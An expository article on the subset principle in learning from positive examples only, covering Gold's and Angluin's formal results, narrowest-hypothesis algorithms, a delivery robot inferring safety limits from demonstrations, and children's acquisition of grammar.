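# The subset principle: choosing the narrowest rule that fits when every example is positive

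## Learning what is allowed from examples of what is allowed

Under the subset principle, a learner who sees only examples of what belongs to a set should prefer the narrowest guess that covers them. This is because further examples can reveal that a guess is too narrow, but not that it is too broad. Learning theorists worked out the problem from the 1960s on, and linguists who study how children acquire grammar named the rule. Roboticists have since met the same problem in machines that must infer unstated limits from recordings of safe behavior.

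### The parts of the problem

Learnability theory, the branch of theoretical computer science that studies which learning problems can be solved, divides each problem into four parts. Steven Pinker's chapter *Language Acquisition* describes them for a child learning a language. They are a class of possible languages, one of which is the target; an environment that supplies information; a strategy for forming and checking guesses; and a criterion of success. The criterion may require the child to arrive at the exact target after some fixed time, or only at an approximation to it. The field's theorems show how assumptions about three of these parts constrain the other.

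All of this applies beyond language, since the target set can be any collection of items, such as the sentences of English or the runs a robot may make without breaking its limits. The hypothesis class is the collection of candidate sets, or hypotheses, from which the learner chooses. A positive example is an item the learner knows is in the target set, and a negative example is one it knows is outside. A hypothesis is consistent if it contains every positive example so far. As Pinker notes, infinitely many hypotheses fit any finite sample, so the learner needs some other basis for choosing.

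How hard the choice is depends on the kind of examples the learner gets. *A multiple process solution to the logical problem of language acquisition* (MacWhinney, 2004) describes two kinds that E. M. Gold, the pioneer of formal learning theory, compared in 1967. In informant presentation, an infallible informant tells the learner whether each sentence it tries is acceptable. In text presentation, the learner receives only acceptable sentences.

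MacWhinney reprints an exchange from 1966 in which a mother tells her child to say "Nobody likes me" instead of "Nobody don't like me." After eight rounds and a plea to listen carefully, the child says "Nobody don't likes me." The mother had supplied a negative example, but the child kept the double negative. Researchers disagree about how much correction children get and how much of it they use. The subset principle applies to learners who get no correction.

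A child learning English hears regular past tenses such as "walked" and "played," and also hears "went." The regular verbs suggest a rule of adding "-ed," which produces "goed." The child must end up with a grammar that allows "went" and excludes "goed," though she hears only "went." Hearing "went" doesn't rule out "goed," because some English verbs have two past tenses, such as "dreamed" and "dreamt," and a grammar with both "went" and "goed" accounts for everything her parents say.

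The second case is a delivery robot. Its operators have recorded three safe runs, each written as a speed in meters per second and a load in kilograms: (1, 2), (2, 5) and (4, 3). Each run is a safe demonstration, a recorded behavior known to respect the constraints, and so a positive example of what is permitted. The true limits are a speed of 0 to 5 m/s and a load of 0 to 6 kg, and the permitted set is every combination within them. The robot is not given these limits, and it has no record of a run that broke one.

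*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) addresses a closely related problem in motion planning. Its learner is given the quantity that the demonstrators were trying to minimize, so it can treat a trajectory with a lower value as unsafe if they passed it over. The delivery robot has no such source of negative examples.

### Four ways for a guess to be wrong

A wrong guess can relate to the target in four ways, and Pinker illustrates each with the past tense. His illustration still works if the only possible sentences are "we went" and "we broke it," which are English, and "we goed" and "we breaked it," which are not.

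Suppose the child's guess is disjoint from English, so that she accepts only "we goed" and "we breaked it." Hearing a parent say either "we went" or "we broke it" refutes her guess. Suppose instead that the guess overlaps with English, so that she accepts "we went" and "we breaked it." Then "we went" is consistent with her guess, but "we broke it" refutes it. The guess may also be smaller than the target. A child who accepts only "we went" makes no errors, and hearing "we broke it" shows her that English includes more than she guessed. A guess that contains only part of the target, and nothing outside it, is an undershoot.

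The remaining possibility is that she accepts all four sentences. Her parents say "we went" and "we broke it," and her guess allows both. They could talk for years without producing a sentence that counts against it. She needs a negative example, in this case the information that "we goed" is not English.

If *H* is the guess and *T* is the target, a positive example is a member of *T* and refutes *H* only if it lies outside *H*. Only the members of *T* that are missing from *H*, the set *T* \ *H*, can therefore refute the guess. This set has members when the guess is disjoint from the target, partly overlaps it or is too small. It is empty when *H* contains all of *T*, so no positive example can refute a superset error, which is a guess that contains the whole target and more. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), a theoretical paper on what an algorithm can learn to identify or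 generate from examples, attributes the difficulty of learning from positive examples to this problem.

*T* \ *H* is also empty when the guess is correct, so every new example fits whether the learner has found the truth or made a superset error. Suppose the robot guesses that it may travel at up to 10 m/s with up to 20 kg. All three runs fit that guess, and so would a thousand more safe runs. These successes would be no reason to prefer the guess to the true limits.

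A learner that may ask questions can test whether its rule is too broad. In the rule-discovery games of *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a test of inductive reasoning in language models, players propose items and learn whether each conforms to a hidden rule. Players whose own rule is too broad can find this out conclusively only by proposing an item that their own rule allows and learning that it doesn't conform to the hidden one. (When the two rules partly overlap, either answer can refute the player's guess, given the right item.) The robot could run the same kind of test by driving at 8 m/s to see what happens, but its owners want to avoid that experiment. The child can test her rule more safely by saying "goed" and watching her parents, but this helps only if they react in a way she can use.

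Children do seem to make superset errors. Some go through a stage of using both "broke" and "breaked," and Pinker also cites "Don't giggle me!", where a child extends the pattern of "I melted the ice" to a verb that does not allow it. Such errors are fairly rare. Pinker puts the rate for a mixed group of errors that includes "mens" and "wents" at between 0.1% and 8% of the opportunities for making them. How children stop making superset errors is a puzzle, because they have to give up part of an earlier guess, a step known as retrenchment, and nothing in their parents' correct speech contradicts that part.

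One possible explanation is indirect negative evidence, where the child infers that a form is excluded because she expected to hear it by now and hasn't. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) mentions this idea that absence of evidence can sometimes be evidence of absence. It also describes an algorithm that overcomes overgeneralization with probability 1 under fairly broad conditions, given enough data and computing time, which is a more hopeful result than Gold's. The inference requires some assumption about how the examples arose. For example, none of the robot's three runs is faster than 4 m/s, but three runs are too few to tell whether faster runs are forbidden or nobody was in a hurry on those days.

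### Preferring the smaller guess

The subset principle keeps the learner from making superset errors. Informally, the learner must never adopt a hypothesis if a proper subset of it, meaning a smaller candidate that lies wholly inside it, fits the same data. A hypothesis that fits the data and has no smaller fitting hypothesis inside it is called a narrowest hypothesis, and the learner may adopt only these.

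If the target is in the hypothesis class, it is itself a consistent hypothesis, because it contains all the positive examples. A guess that strictly contained the target would therefore not be a narrowest consistent hypothesis. So a learner that obeys the principle never makes a superset error, and whenever its guess is wrong, some member of the target lies outside the guess and can expose the mistake. Whether such corrections eventually lead to the target is a separate question, which Gold and later Dana Angluin answered with theorems about particular hypothesis classes.

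A conservative learner, which changes its guess only when a new example contradicts it, still needs to start with a narrow guess. If it begins with a grammar that allows both "went" and "goed," no sentence of English will contradict that grammar, so the learner will never change it.

The principle does not always pick out a single guess, because there may be several narrowest hypotheses. For example, a class might consist of the sets {1} and {2} and every triple {1, 2, *k*}, where *k* is a whole number greater than 2. After the learner sees 1 and 2, every triple is consistent with the examples and none lies inside another, so the principle gives no reason to choose {1, 2, 3} over {1, 2, 50}.

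A more cautious learner could accept only the items that all the consistent hypotheses share, here 1 and 2. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) points out that this intersection never admits an item wrongly, because the target is one of the sets being intersected. In this example, however, {1, 2} is not a member of the class, so the learner knows its answer is incomplete. For the robot, the intersection is the certified set, the behaviors that every consistent hypothesis permits.

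The subset principle lets a learner generalize only if the hypothesis class is restricted. If the class contained every possible set of items, the list of examples would itself be a candidate, and it would be a subset of every other candidate that fits the examples. A learner following the principle would therefore choose the list. The child would accept only the sentences she had already heard, and the robot would treat only exact repeats of its three runs as allowed.

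MacWhinney illustrates this with strings of letters. His learner has seen ABD and AC, and stores them as paths through a small network. When it sees ACD, it adds another path. This learner cannot overgeneralize, because its grammar is only an organized summary of its input. He compares this with a grammar made of rules with optional parts, which produces the same three strings and also ACBD. (He calls this grammar non-finite, although the rules as printed yield only six strings. This does not affect the argument.) If ACBD is not in the language, a learner that adopts the rules will never find out from positive examples. A learner that stores only the strings it has seen will leave out ACBD until it sees that string, even if the language allows it.

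So a learner of this kind can generalize only because its hypothesis class leaves some candidates out. Pinker concludes that there can be no all-purpose learning machine, since a machine must in some sense know something about its domain in advance. How much of that knowledge is innate in the child is disputed, but the robot's has to come from an engineer. An engineer who admits only hypotheses that combine one range of speeds with one range of loads has already assumed that a heavier load never lowers the permitted speed. The three runs did not establish this, and if it is false, the target is outside the class and the guarantee against superset errors no longer holds.

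### What each kind of error costs

Even with a sensible class of rules, the principle guards against overgeneralizing at a greater risk of choosing a rule that is too narrow. The reason to accept that risk is that overgeneralizing may be permanent if no negative example corrects it. A child who settled on the larger grammar would say "goed" for life. The robot could eventually get the missing negative example by having an accident.

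Undershooting is easier to correct than overshooting for a learner that drops a guess as soon as an example contradicts it, because a single positive example can expose the error. This advantage is weaker for a learner that shifts its confidence gradually. *Performance and competence intertwined* (2025), a computational study of the stage at which English-speaking children leave out the subjects of sentences, considers a learner that adjusts the weights of rival grammars sentence by sentence. Without a preference for subsets, this learner can converge on a grammar that is too large. The preference makes it credit the smaller grammar for every sentence that both grammars can handle. If the larger grammar is the right one, the learner then reaches it only when enough sentences arrive that the smaller grammar cannot handle, and in the worst case it never does.

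Learning too narrow a rule can hinder a machine's work from the first day. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) presents a method that builds a deliberately conservative safe set from safe demonstrations and then looks for the best behavior inside it. But a region that is guaranteed safe can be so small or disconnected that no plan leads from start to goal. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) reports this problem with earlier work. Its method lets the robot cross ground that may be unsafe while keeping the expected number of violations low, which gives up part of the guarantee. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) reports that many methods in the field try to prevent overly cautious constraints.

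Correcting a rule that is too narrow also depends on getting more examples. A child hears thousands of new sentences a week, but the delivery robot has only three recorded runs. If nobody records a fourth, it will keep refusing any permitted runs that its first guess left out.

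## Guessing small first: formal results and algorithms, 1967–1990

The delivery robot may never get a fourth recorded run, but in the setting Gold introduced in 1967, the examples never run out. A shortage of data therefore cannot explain a learner's failure. Gold asked which hypothesis classes a learner could master under these conditions. His answer and later work show when narrow first guesses lead to the target.

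### Gold's endless stream

A teacher picks a target set from the hypothesis class and presents its members one at a time, forever. The teacher may choose any order and repeat items, but must present every member at least once. The learner makes a guess after each example. It succeeds if it eventually guesses the target and never changes its guess again. Gold called this identification in the limit.

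Shafer's (2021) lecture notes, which share the title of Gold's paper, *Language Identification in the Limit*, illustrate the setting with a guessing game about sets of whole numbers. The teacher presents 6, and the learner guesses {6}. After 18, the learner switches to the multiples of 6, which also include the next example, 60. After 14, it switches to the even numbers, which include the next example, 1002. If the target is the set of even numbers, the learner has already succeeded, although nobody tells it so and it can't be sure that the next example will fit. If the target is just these five numbers, the learner has made a superset error and has no reason to change its guess.

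By this standard, a learner that guessed "English" whatever it heard would learn English. Gold therefore required a single learner to succeed on every set in the class, for every order of presentation. His negative result depends on how the sets in a class are nested, and the sets themselves can be very simple. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, complains that several well-known books on language and the mind miss this and treat the result as a finding about languages that are too complex to learn.

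### One infinite set too many

A learner can master the class of all finite sets of whole numbers by always guessing the set of numbers seen so far. This strategy obeys the subset principle at every step. If the target is {3, 8, 20}, the guess is correct once all three numbers have appeared, and it never changes again.

If the class also includes the set of all whole numbers, the cautious learner fails on that set. Its guess is always finite and changes with each new number, so the learner never settles.

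A bolder learner might guess "all whole numbers" after seeing 1 to 100. If the target is only the numbers from 1 to 100, the teacher has nothing new to present, and every repeated number fits the guess. The learner therefore never corrects its superset error.

The bold learner could retreat to the finite list whenever 1,000 examples pass without a new number, which is a form of indirect negative evidence. Johnson includes a very similar rule among the strategies that Gold's theorem covers. The rule works when the target is the numbers from 1 to 100. But if the target is all whole numbers, the teacher may repeat old numbers until the learner retreats, present 101, wait for the learner to become bold again, and then repeat the cycle with the next new number. Every whole number eventually appears, and the learner changes its guess infinitely often. Gold's setting has no probabilities, so a number's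 long absence from the examples is never evidence that it is outside the target.

Gold proved that no other strategy does better. Shafer's version of the proof assumes that some learner succeeds on every set in the enlarged class, including the set of all whole numbers. Some finite sequence of examples must then lead the learner to guess "all whole numbers" and keep that guess whatever numbers follow. If there were no such sequence, the teacher could always find further numbers that make the learner change its guess. By alternating these with 1, 2, 3 and so on, the teacher would present every whole number while keeping the learner from settling, so the learner would fail on the infinite set, contrary to the assumption.

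The sequence therefore exists, and because it is finite, its numbers form a finite set, which also belongs to the class. Suppose the teacher picks that set as the target, presents the sequence, and then repeats its first number forever. The learner keeps wrongly guessing "all whole numbers".

The same argument works for any class that contains every finite set and at least one infinite set. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, note that this covers the regular and the context-free languages, two families of formal languages that linguists and computer scientists commonly use. Johnson quotes a psychologist who recalled that the theorem had a "chilling effect" on his field.

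Large classes can still be easy to learn. If no two sets in an infinite class share a member, one example is enough to identify the target. Shafer gives another easy class, the sets that leave out exactly one whole number. The learner guesses that the missing number is the smallest one it has not yet seen. If the teacher's set leaves out 17, the guess is right as soon as 1 to 16 have all appeared.

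This class also becomes unlearnable when the set of all whole numbers is added to it. After any finite number of examples, infinitely many of the sets with one number missing still fit, and each of them is a proper subset of the set of all whole numbers. A learner that follows the subset principle can therefore never guess the largest set. The same is true of the class of all finite sets plus one infinite set. In both classes, such a learner can still learn all the other sets.

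The usual solution is to make the class of languages smaller. In *Inductive Inference from Positive Data Is Powerful* (1990), Shinohara considered languages defined by a kind of logic program with finitely many axioms. With no limit on the number of axioms, a restricted form of these programs can define every context-sensitive language, a larger family than the context-free languages. Shinohara showed that under any fixed limit, a learner can succeed from positive examples alone. By Gold's theorem, a limited class that contains an infinite language can't also contain every finite language, because a learner would then fail on it.

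### Putting subsets before supersets

Gold's positive results often rely on a method he called identification by enumeration. The learner has a list of all the hypotheses and always guesses the first one that is consistent with the examples so far, so it never returns to a hypothesis that an example has contradicted.

Whether this works depends on the order of the list. Suppose the class consists of {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, and the list begins with {1, 2, 3}. Every example from any of the three sets fits that first hypothesis, so the learner never changes it. If the list instead runs from {1} up to {1, 2, 3}, the learner moves to a larger set only when it sees a number outside the current one.

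The general rule is to list every set before its supersets. By the time the learner guesses a set *H*, the examples have ruled out every earlier set on the list, including every proper subset of *H* in the class. *H* is therefore a narrowest hypothesis that fits, so the learner is obeying the subset principle. The learner also reaches the target. Suppose the target is 40th on the list. Any other set containing the whole target would come later, so each of the 39 earlier sets lacks some member of the target. The teacher must eventually present these missing members, which rules out all 39 sets. The learner then guesses the target and keeps it.

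Every finite class can be sorted in this way, so every finite class is learnable from positive examples. An infinite class has such a list exactly when each set in it has only finitely many proper subsets in the class. The sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on meet this condition. Adding the set of all whole numbers breaks it, because that set would have to come after infinitely many others, and every position on the list has only finitely many sets before it.

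A class with no such list can still be learnable. One example is the class of sets of the form "every whole number from *n* up." The set from 1 up contains the set from 2 up, which contains the set from 3 up, and so on forever. A list with subsets first would have to begin with the smallest of these sets, and there isn't one. The learner can succeed without a list by guessing the narrowest set that fits its examples. If it has seen 12, 9 and 30, it guesses "every whole number from 9 up." Its guess will be right as soon as the target's smallest member appears.

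So the list is only one way of obeying the principle. In 1980 Angluin gave the general condition for learnability in Gold's setting. Every set in the class must have a finite "tell-tale" sample that fits none of that set's proper subsets in the class, and an algorithm must be able to enumerate those samples.

### Learners that change only when contradicted

Angluin also studied conservative learners, which change a guess only when an example contradicts it. The learner that works through a list and the one that guesses "every number from 9 up" are both conservative. The bold learner that drops its guess after 1,000 uneventful examples is not, because none of them contradicted that guess.

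A conservative learner that succeeds on every set in its class must obey the subset principle. Suppose it guessed *H* while a smaller set in the class, *K*, contained in *H*, also fitted the examples. If the target were *K*, guessing *H* would be a superset error, so the learner would keep *H* forever and fail on *K*. However, a learner can obey the subset principle without being conservative. In the class with the triples {1, 2, *k*}, a learner that has seen only 1 and 2 could switch back and forth between {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 50} without breaking the principle.

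Learners that are conservative in this way cannot learn some classes that other learners can. Lange and Zeugmann proved this with a class built on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop. No algorithm can do this for every program. Lange and colleagues sketch the proof in their survey.

Every computer program in the example has a number, and each item pairs a program's number *k* with a count of 0, 1, 2 and so on. For each program *k*, the class contains a full set that pairs *k* with every count. If program *k* stops after *s* steps when run on its own number, the class also contains smaller sets for *k*, with the counts from 0 to 1, from 0 to 2, and so on up to *s*. If the program never stops, the full set is the only one for *k*.

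A learner that doesn't have to be conservative can learn this class. It reads *k* from the first example, guesses the full set, and runs program *k* for a little longer after each new example. If the program never stops, the full set was the only candidate and the guess is right. If the program stops, the learner can work out which smaller sets exist and switch to the narrowest one that fits. In switching, it abandons the full set because of its own calculation, even though every example so far fits that set.

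Suppose a conservative learner could also master the class. Somebody could then use it to solve the halting problem. They would show the learner program *k* with the counts 0, 1, 2 and so on, until its guess included every count shown so far and also the next one. This must happen eventually, since the target might be the full set. Say it happens just after the count 500. If program *k* were going to stop after 500 steps or more, the set of counts from 0 to 500 would be in the class. That set would fit all the examples and lie strictly inside the learner's guess, so a conservative learner would fail on it. But this learner never fails, so if the program hasn't stopped within 500 steps, it never will. Running it for 500 steps would therefore settle whether it ever stops. Since no algorithm can settle this question for every program, no such conservative learner exists.

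Every sample in this class has a single narrowest hypothesis, but no algorithm can always find it, because that would require determining whether the program stops. Lange and colleagues conclude that a learner working from positive examples cannot always avoid overgeneralizing. A machine may therefore be unable to follow the subset principle even where the right answer is well defined.

### Guessing sets outside the class

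The learners so far have mostly guessed sets that could be the target. Gold found that restricting guesses to such sets doesn't change which classes ordinary learners can master. The restriction can matter for conservative learners, as it does in a variant of the halting example that Lange and colleagues describe.

In the variant, the smaller sets have a gap. If program *k* stops after *s* steps, a smaller set contains the counts from 0 up to some number below *s*, omits the rest up to *s*, and contains every count above *s*. A conservative learner that may guess only members of the class fails here for much the same reason as before.

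A conservative learner with a wider choice of guesses can succeed by first guessing the set of counts *z* for which program *k* is still running after *z* steps. Anyone can check whether a count belongs to this set by running the program for that many steps. If the program never stops, the set contains every count, and the guess is correct. If it stops after *s* steps, the set contains only the counts below *s*. This set may not be in the class, but guessing it can't be a superset error, because every possible target also has counts above *s*. The teacher must eventually present one of those counts, which contradicts the guess. The learner can then run the program long enough to find *s*, and it then knows all the remaining candidates.

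Adding hypotheses can thus make safe learning easier. Lange and Zeugmann proved that if a conservative learner can learn a class by guessing sets outside it, the class is part of a larger one that a conservative learner can learn by guessing only sets in that larger class. Lange and colleagues suggest that in such cases the original problem may have been "posed too specifically."

### Computing the narrowest guess

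Working through a list of hypotheses can take a very long time, even if the list is in the right order. In the 1970s, researchers in artificial intelligence found classes in which a program can build the narrowest hypothesis directly from the examples.

Gordon Plotkin did this for logical terms in 1970. A term is an expression, such as likes(ann, mother(ann)), that combines names and function symbols. A term with variables covers every expression that results from filling them in. For example, likes(*X*, mother(*X*)) covers likes(ann, mother(ann)) but not likes(ann, mother(bob)), because both occurrences of *X* must stand for the same thing. The least general generalization of two terms is the narrowest term that covers both.

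The encyclopedia article *Anti unification* describes Plotkin's algorithm, which compares two terms. If both begin with the same function symbol and have the same number of arguments, the algorithm keeps the symbol and compares the arguments pair by pair. Otherwise, it replaces the two terms with a variable, always using the same variable for the same pair.

Given the terms likes(ann, mother(ann)) and likes(bob, mother(bob)), the algorithm keeps "likes" because both terms begin with it. The first arguments, "ann" and "bob," differ, so it replaces the pair with *X*. The second arguments both begin with "mother," so it keeps that too and compares what is inside. There it finds "ann" and "bob" again and must reuse *X*. The result is likes(*X*, mother(*X*)), which means that people like their own mothers.

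If the algorithm had used a new variable the second time, the result would have been likes(*X*, mother(*Y*)). This covers the two examples, but it also covers likes(ann, mother(bob)), which isn't needed to fit them. Any other term that covers both examples also covers everything that likes(*X*, mother(*X*)) covers. The narrowest answer is therefore unique, apart from variable names.

To add another example, the algorithm compares it with the previous result. Suppose the new example is likes(carl, carl). Comparing it with likes(*X*, mother(*X*)) pairs *X* with "carl" and mother(*X*) with "carl." These pairs differ, so they get different variables, and the result is likes(*Y*, *Z*). One unusual example has widened the hypothesis from "people like their own mothers" to "anything likes anything." The narrower hypothesis "people like their own mothers or themselves" would also fit, but a single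 term can't express it.

Plotkin extended the method to clauses, which are logical rules such as "if *x* has property *P*, then so does *f*(*x*)." To decide whether one rule is more general than another, he used a test called subsumption, which compares the form of the rules. A rule can logically imply another without subsuming it. For example, applying the rule above twice shows that if *x* has property *P*, then so does *f*(*f*(*x*)), but the first rule does not subsume this second one. A least generalization under subsumption may therefore not be the least under logical implication.

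Tom Mitchell worked on a similar problem between 1977 and 1982, mostly using examples described by a fixed list of attributes. He called the set of all consistent hypotheses the version space. The narrowest of these hypotheses form its specific boundary, and the widest form its general boundary. Positive examples widen the specific boundary, and negative examples narrow the general boundary. With only positive examples, the general boundary remains the hypothesis that accepts everything, so all the learning takes place at the specific boundary.

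The procedure called Find-S in Mitchell's 1997 textbook follows a single hypothesis along the specific boundary. Suppose the robot's operators describe each safe run by the state of the floor, the kind of load and the position of the door. A hypothesis gives each attribute either one required value or "any." Find-S starts by copying the first example. When a later example conflicts with a required value, Find-S changes that value to "any" and leaves the others alone.

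| Safe run | Floor | Load | Door | Hypothesis after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | boxed | open | dry, boxed, open |
| 2 | dry | boxed | closed | dry, boxed, any |
| 3 | dry | loose | open | dry, any, any |

The final hypothesis still requires a dry floor, since the robot has never had a safe run on a wet one. But it allows a loose load with a closed door, a combination that none of the three runs included. Perhaps loose loads tend to fall off when the robot pushes a door open. Even the narrowest hypothesis available to Find-S goes beyond the evidence, because every hypothesis in its class that allows all three recorded runs also allows this combination.

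### When there is only one narrowest guess

Plotkin's algorithm and Find-S always end up with one narrowest hypothesis, whereas the triples {1, 2, *k*} left the learner with infinitely many. The outcome depends on whether the class is closed under intersection, meaning that whenever some of its sets overlap, their shared part is also in the class.

If a class has this property, any sample that fits at least one of its sets has a single narrowest consistent hypothesis, which is the intersection of all the consistent ones. The intersection contains the whole sample because each of those hypotheses does, and it belongs to the class, so it is also a consistent hypothesis. It lies inside every other consistent hypothesis, so none is narrower. The triples lack this property because {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 50} share only {1, 2}, which isn't in the class. If {1, 2} were added to the class, it would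 be the single narrowest guess for a learner that had seen 1 and 2.

As long as the target is in the class, the intersection never admits an item wrongly, so the learner's only errors are omissions. The guess can only grow as more examples arrive. Learning theorists call the method of always guessing this intersection the closure algorithm. In a 1987 paper on learning Boolean functions, B. K. Natarajan tied closure under intersection to learning from positive examples with one-sided error, meaning that the learner may wrongly reject an item but never wrongly accepts one. Sample-size bounds give the number of random examples that is enough to make the omitted part small with high probability.

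A learner can sometimes use intersections even when the class isn't closed under them. Angluin studied languages defined by simple patterns, in which parts of a string may repeat one or more times. Any given string belongs to only finitely many of these languages. Lange and colleagues describe how a learner can collect the languages that fit its examples and guess their intersection, even if that intersection isn't in the class. If it can compute the full collection from the first example, it then only has to remove languages that new examples contradict. Such a learner is conservative, because it changes its guess only when a new example is outside one of the collected languages, and therefore outside their intersection.

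The method no longer works if the repeated parts of a pattern may also occur zero times. Every string then fits infinitely many patterns, because a pattern can contain extra parts that the string leaves out. Angluin proved that no learner can master this second class of patterns from positive examples if the alphabet has at least two letters.

### Three runs and five answers

The narrowest hypothesis depends on the hypothesis class as well as the examples, and for the delivery robot it differs greatly from one class to another. The robot's safe runs were at 1 m/s with 2 kg, 2 m/s with 5 kg, and 4 m/s with 3 kg. The true limits are 5 m/s and 6 kg, so on a chart of speed against load the permitted set is a rectangle with an area of 30.

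If the class contains every possible set, the narrowest hypothesis is the three points, which have no area. If the engineer admits only convex sets, where any mixture of two permitted runs is also permitted, the narrowest hypothesis is the triangle with the three runs at its corners. Moving from the first run to the second adds 1 m/s and 3 kg, and from the first to the third adds 3 m/s and 1 kg. The triangle's area is half the difference between 3 × 3 and 1 × 1, which is 4.

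If the class consists of rectangles, each with one range of speeds and one range of loads, the robot may travel at 1 to 4 m/s carrying 2 to 5 kg. This rectangle has an area of 3 × 3 = 9.

The engineer might instead assume that going slower or carrying less is always allowed. Each safe run then adds a rectangle of allowed combinations to the chart, stretching from zero speed and zero load up to that run. The second run's rectangle has an area of 2 × 5 = 10, and the third's has an area of 4 × 3 = 12. These overlap in an area of 2 × 3 = 6, and the first run adds no further area, so the total is 10 + 12 − 6 = 16.

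Finally, the class might contain only upper limits, with a maximum speed and a maximum load that don't affect each other. The narrowest hypothesis is then a limit of 4 m/s and 5 kg, with an area of 20.

| Hypothesis class | Area of the narrowest hypothesis | Share of the permitted set | Allows 3 m/s with 4 kg? | Allows 1 m/s with 1 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible set | 0 | 0% | no | no |
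| Convex sets | 4 | 13% | yes | no |
| Rectangles | 9 | 30% | yes | no |
| Slower and lighter always allowed | 16 | 53% | no | yes |
| Pure upper limits | 20 | 67% | yes | yes |

All five classes contain the true permitted set and are closed under intersection, so each guess is the certified set for its class and permits nothing unsafe. But the robot can use two-thirds of the permitted set under one assumption and almost none of it under another. A larger region also doesn't always contain a smaller one. The region with an area of 16 excludes a run at 3 m/s with 4 kg, which the much smaller triangle includes.

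The class also determines which further runs would help. With pure upper limits, one run at 5 m/s and another with 6 kg would make the guess match the permitted set, even if the fast run was light and the heavy run was slow. If the engineer assumes only that slower and lighter is always allowed, the operators would have to record a single run at 5 m/s with 6 kg. For convex sets, they would need a run at each of the four corners of the permitted set, including one with no speed and no load. If the class contains every possible set, no finite number of runs is enough.

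Choosing the class that gives the robot the most freedom can be unsafe. Suppose the real danger is the load's momentum, and speed times load must not exceed 12. The three recorded runs have values of 2, 10 and 12, so all are still safe. But the guesses based on rectangles and on pure upper limits both allow 4 m/s with 5 kg, which gives 20, and even the small triangle includes 3.5 m/s with 3.5 kg, which gives 12.25. The true permitted set is no longer in any of those three classes, so choosing the narrowest hypothesis from them doesn't keep the robot safe. The set is still in the class where slower and lighter is always allowed, and the narrowest guess from that class, with an area of 16, remains entirely safe.

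## The subset principle in linguistics, 1979–1987

An engineer can choose the delivery robot's hypothesis class, but linguists had to work out which one children use. That class must include every human language, and children nearly always find the right one. By the late 1970s, many linguists also believed that children do this without negative examples. These linguists therefore had to explain why children don't end up with grammars that allow too many sentences.

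### What parents correct

Much of the evidence came from a 1970 study by the psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon, who used transcripts of three children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah, talking with their parents at home. They sorted the children's sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones and compared how often the parents responded with approval, such as "That's right," or with disapproval. They found no clear difference between the responses to the two kinds of sentence.

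The parents mostly corrected factual errors rather than grammatical ones. When Eve said "He a girl" about her mother, her mother agreed, because it was true. When Sarah said "There's the animal farmhouse," her mother disagreed, because the building was a lighthouse.

Brown and Hanlon also checked whether children could learn from being misunderstood. Parents answered badly formed questions about as sensibly as well-formed ones. A parent can understand "What you can do?", for example, even though the word order is wrong.

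A study of three families couldn't show that no child ever gets useful correction, and parents might give subtler signals than approval, such as rephrasing a bad sentence. But many linguists took the result to mean that children learn under roughly the conditions Gold had described, with positive examples only. Lust (1986), in *Remarks on the Psychological Reality of the Subset Principle*, cites the study to support the claim that children get little or no significant negative evidence.

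### Baker's problem

In 1979 the linguist C. L. Baker showed how serious this problem was for ordinary English verbs. He asked how an adult's sense of which sentences are acceptable depends on what that person heard as a child, and called this the projection problem. *Baker's Paradox* (2014), a post on a linguistics blog, gives his best-known examples. English speakers can say "John told a story to Bill" or "John told Bill a story," and "promise" works the same way. They can say "John donated a painting to the museum," but not "John donated the museum a painting."

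Some English verbs appear in two patterns, as in "give a book to the library" and "give the library a book." Linguists call this the dative alternation. A child who hears "tell," "promise" and "give" in both patterns might conclude that any verb allowed in the first is also allowed in the second. Everything her parents say fits that rule, but the rule is a superset error because it also allows the ungrammatical "donate the library a book."

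The verb's meaning doesn't obviously help, since donating is a kind of giving. The child also can't wait to hear every verb in both patterns, because she will rarely or never hear some permitted combinations.

Baker's solution was to remove the general rule from the hypothesis class. On his account, children learn verb by verb which patterns are possible, so they never have to unlearn "donate the library a book." He conjectured that they never make this kind of mistake.

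The subset principle instead leaves the general rule in the class but has the child try narrower grammars first. This works only if the class excludes bare lists of the verbs heard so far in each pattern, since a child who could choose such a list would never adopt a broader rule. But adults do extend the pattern to new verbs. When "fax" became a verb, English speakers could say "fax me the report" without first hearing someone else say it. Baker's solution has the same difficulty unless something else explains how speakers do this.

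Children might also use indirect negative evidence. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott (2010) discuss findings that learners track how individual verbs behave and also draw conclusions about verbs in general. Such a learner could notice that many verbs occur in only one pattern, and that "donate" has occurred many times in one pattern and never in the other. She would then have some reason to think that "donate" cannot occur in the second pattern.

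### Dell's optional rules

The linguist François Dell found a similar problem in the sounds of French. French speakers may drop a final liquid ("l" or "r") in some words, so *table* can sound like "tabl" or "tab." Rasin, Berger and colleagues explain in *Learning phonological optionality and opacity from distributional evidence* that this happens only after an obstruent, a consonant such as "b" or "t" that blocks the flow of air. Speakers keep the final "l" of *parle* ("speaks") because it follows an "r."

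A child might be unsure whether speakers must drop the "l" in *table* or merely may. If she wrongly assumes that they must, she expects only "tab" and can correct herself when she hears "tabl." If she wrongly assumes that they may, she expects both forms, so she never hears anything that contradicts her. She should therefore assume that a rule is obligatory until she hears somebody break it.

She faces another choice in learning the actual French rule. She might decide that a final liquid may drop only after an obstruent, or that any final liquid may drop. Both rules fit "tabl," "tab" and "parl." The broader rule also allows the incorrect "par" for *parle*, and no correct French pronunciation will contradict it.

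This was awkward for phonologists, the linguists who study sound systems, because they often assumed that a child prefers the simplest grammar that fits. The broader rule is simpler because it leaves out the condition about obstruents. Dell argued that when one grammar's output is contained in another's, the child should choose the more restrictive grammar, even if it is longer.

Optional rules also cause a more basic difficulty by obscuring the evidence that a rule exists at all. *A unified approach to several learning challenges in phonology* (Rasin, Shefi and Katzir, 2020) illustrates this with the French case, where a child looking for a rule that drops the "l" keeps hearing people pronounce it.

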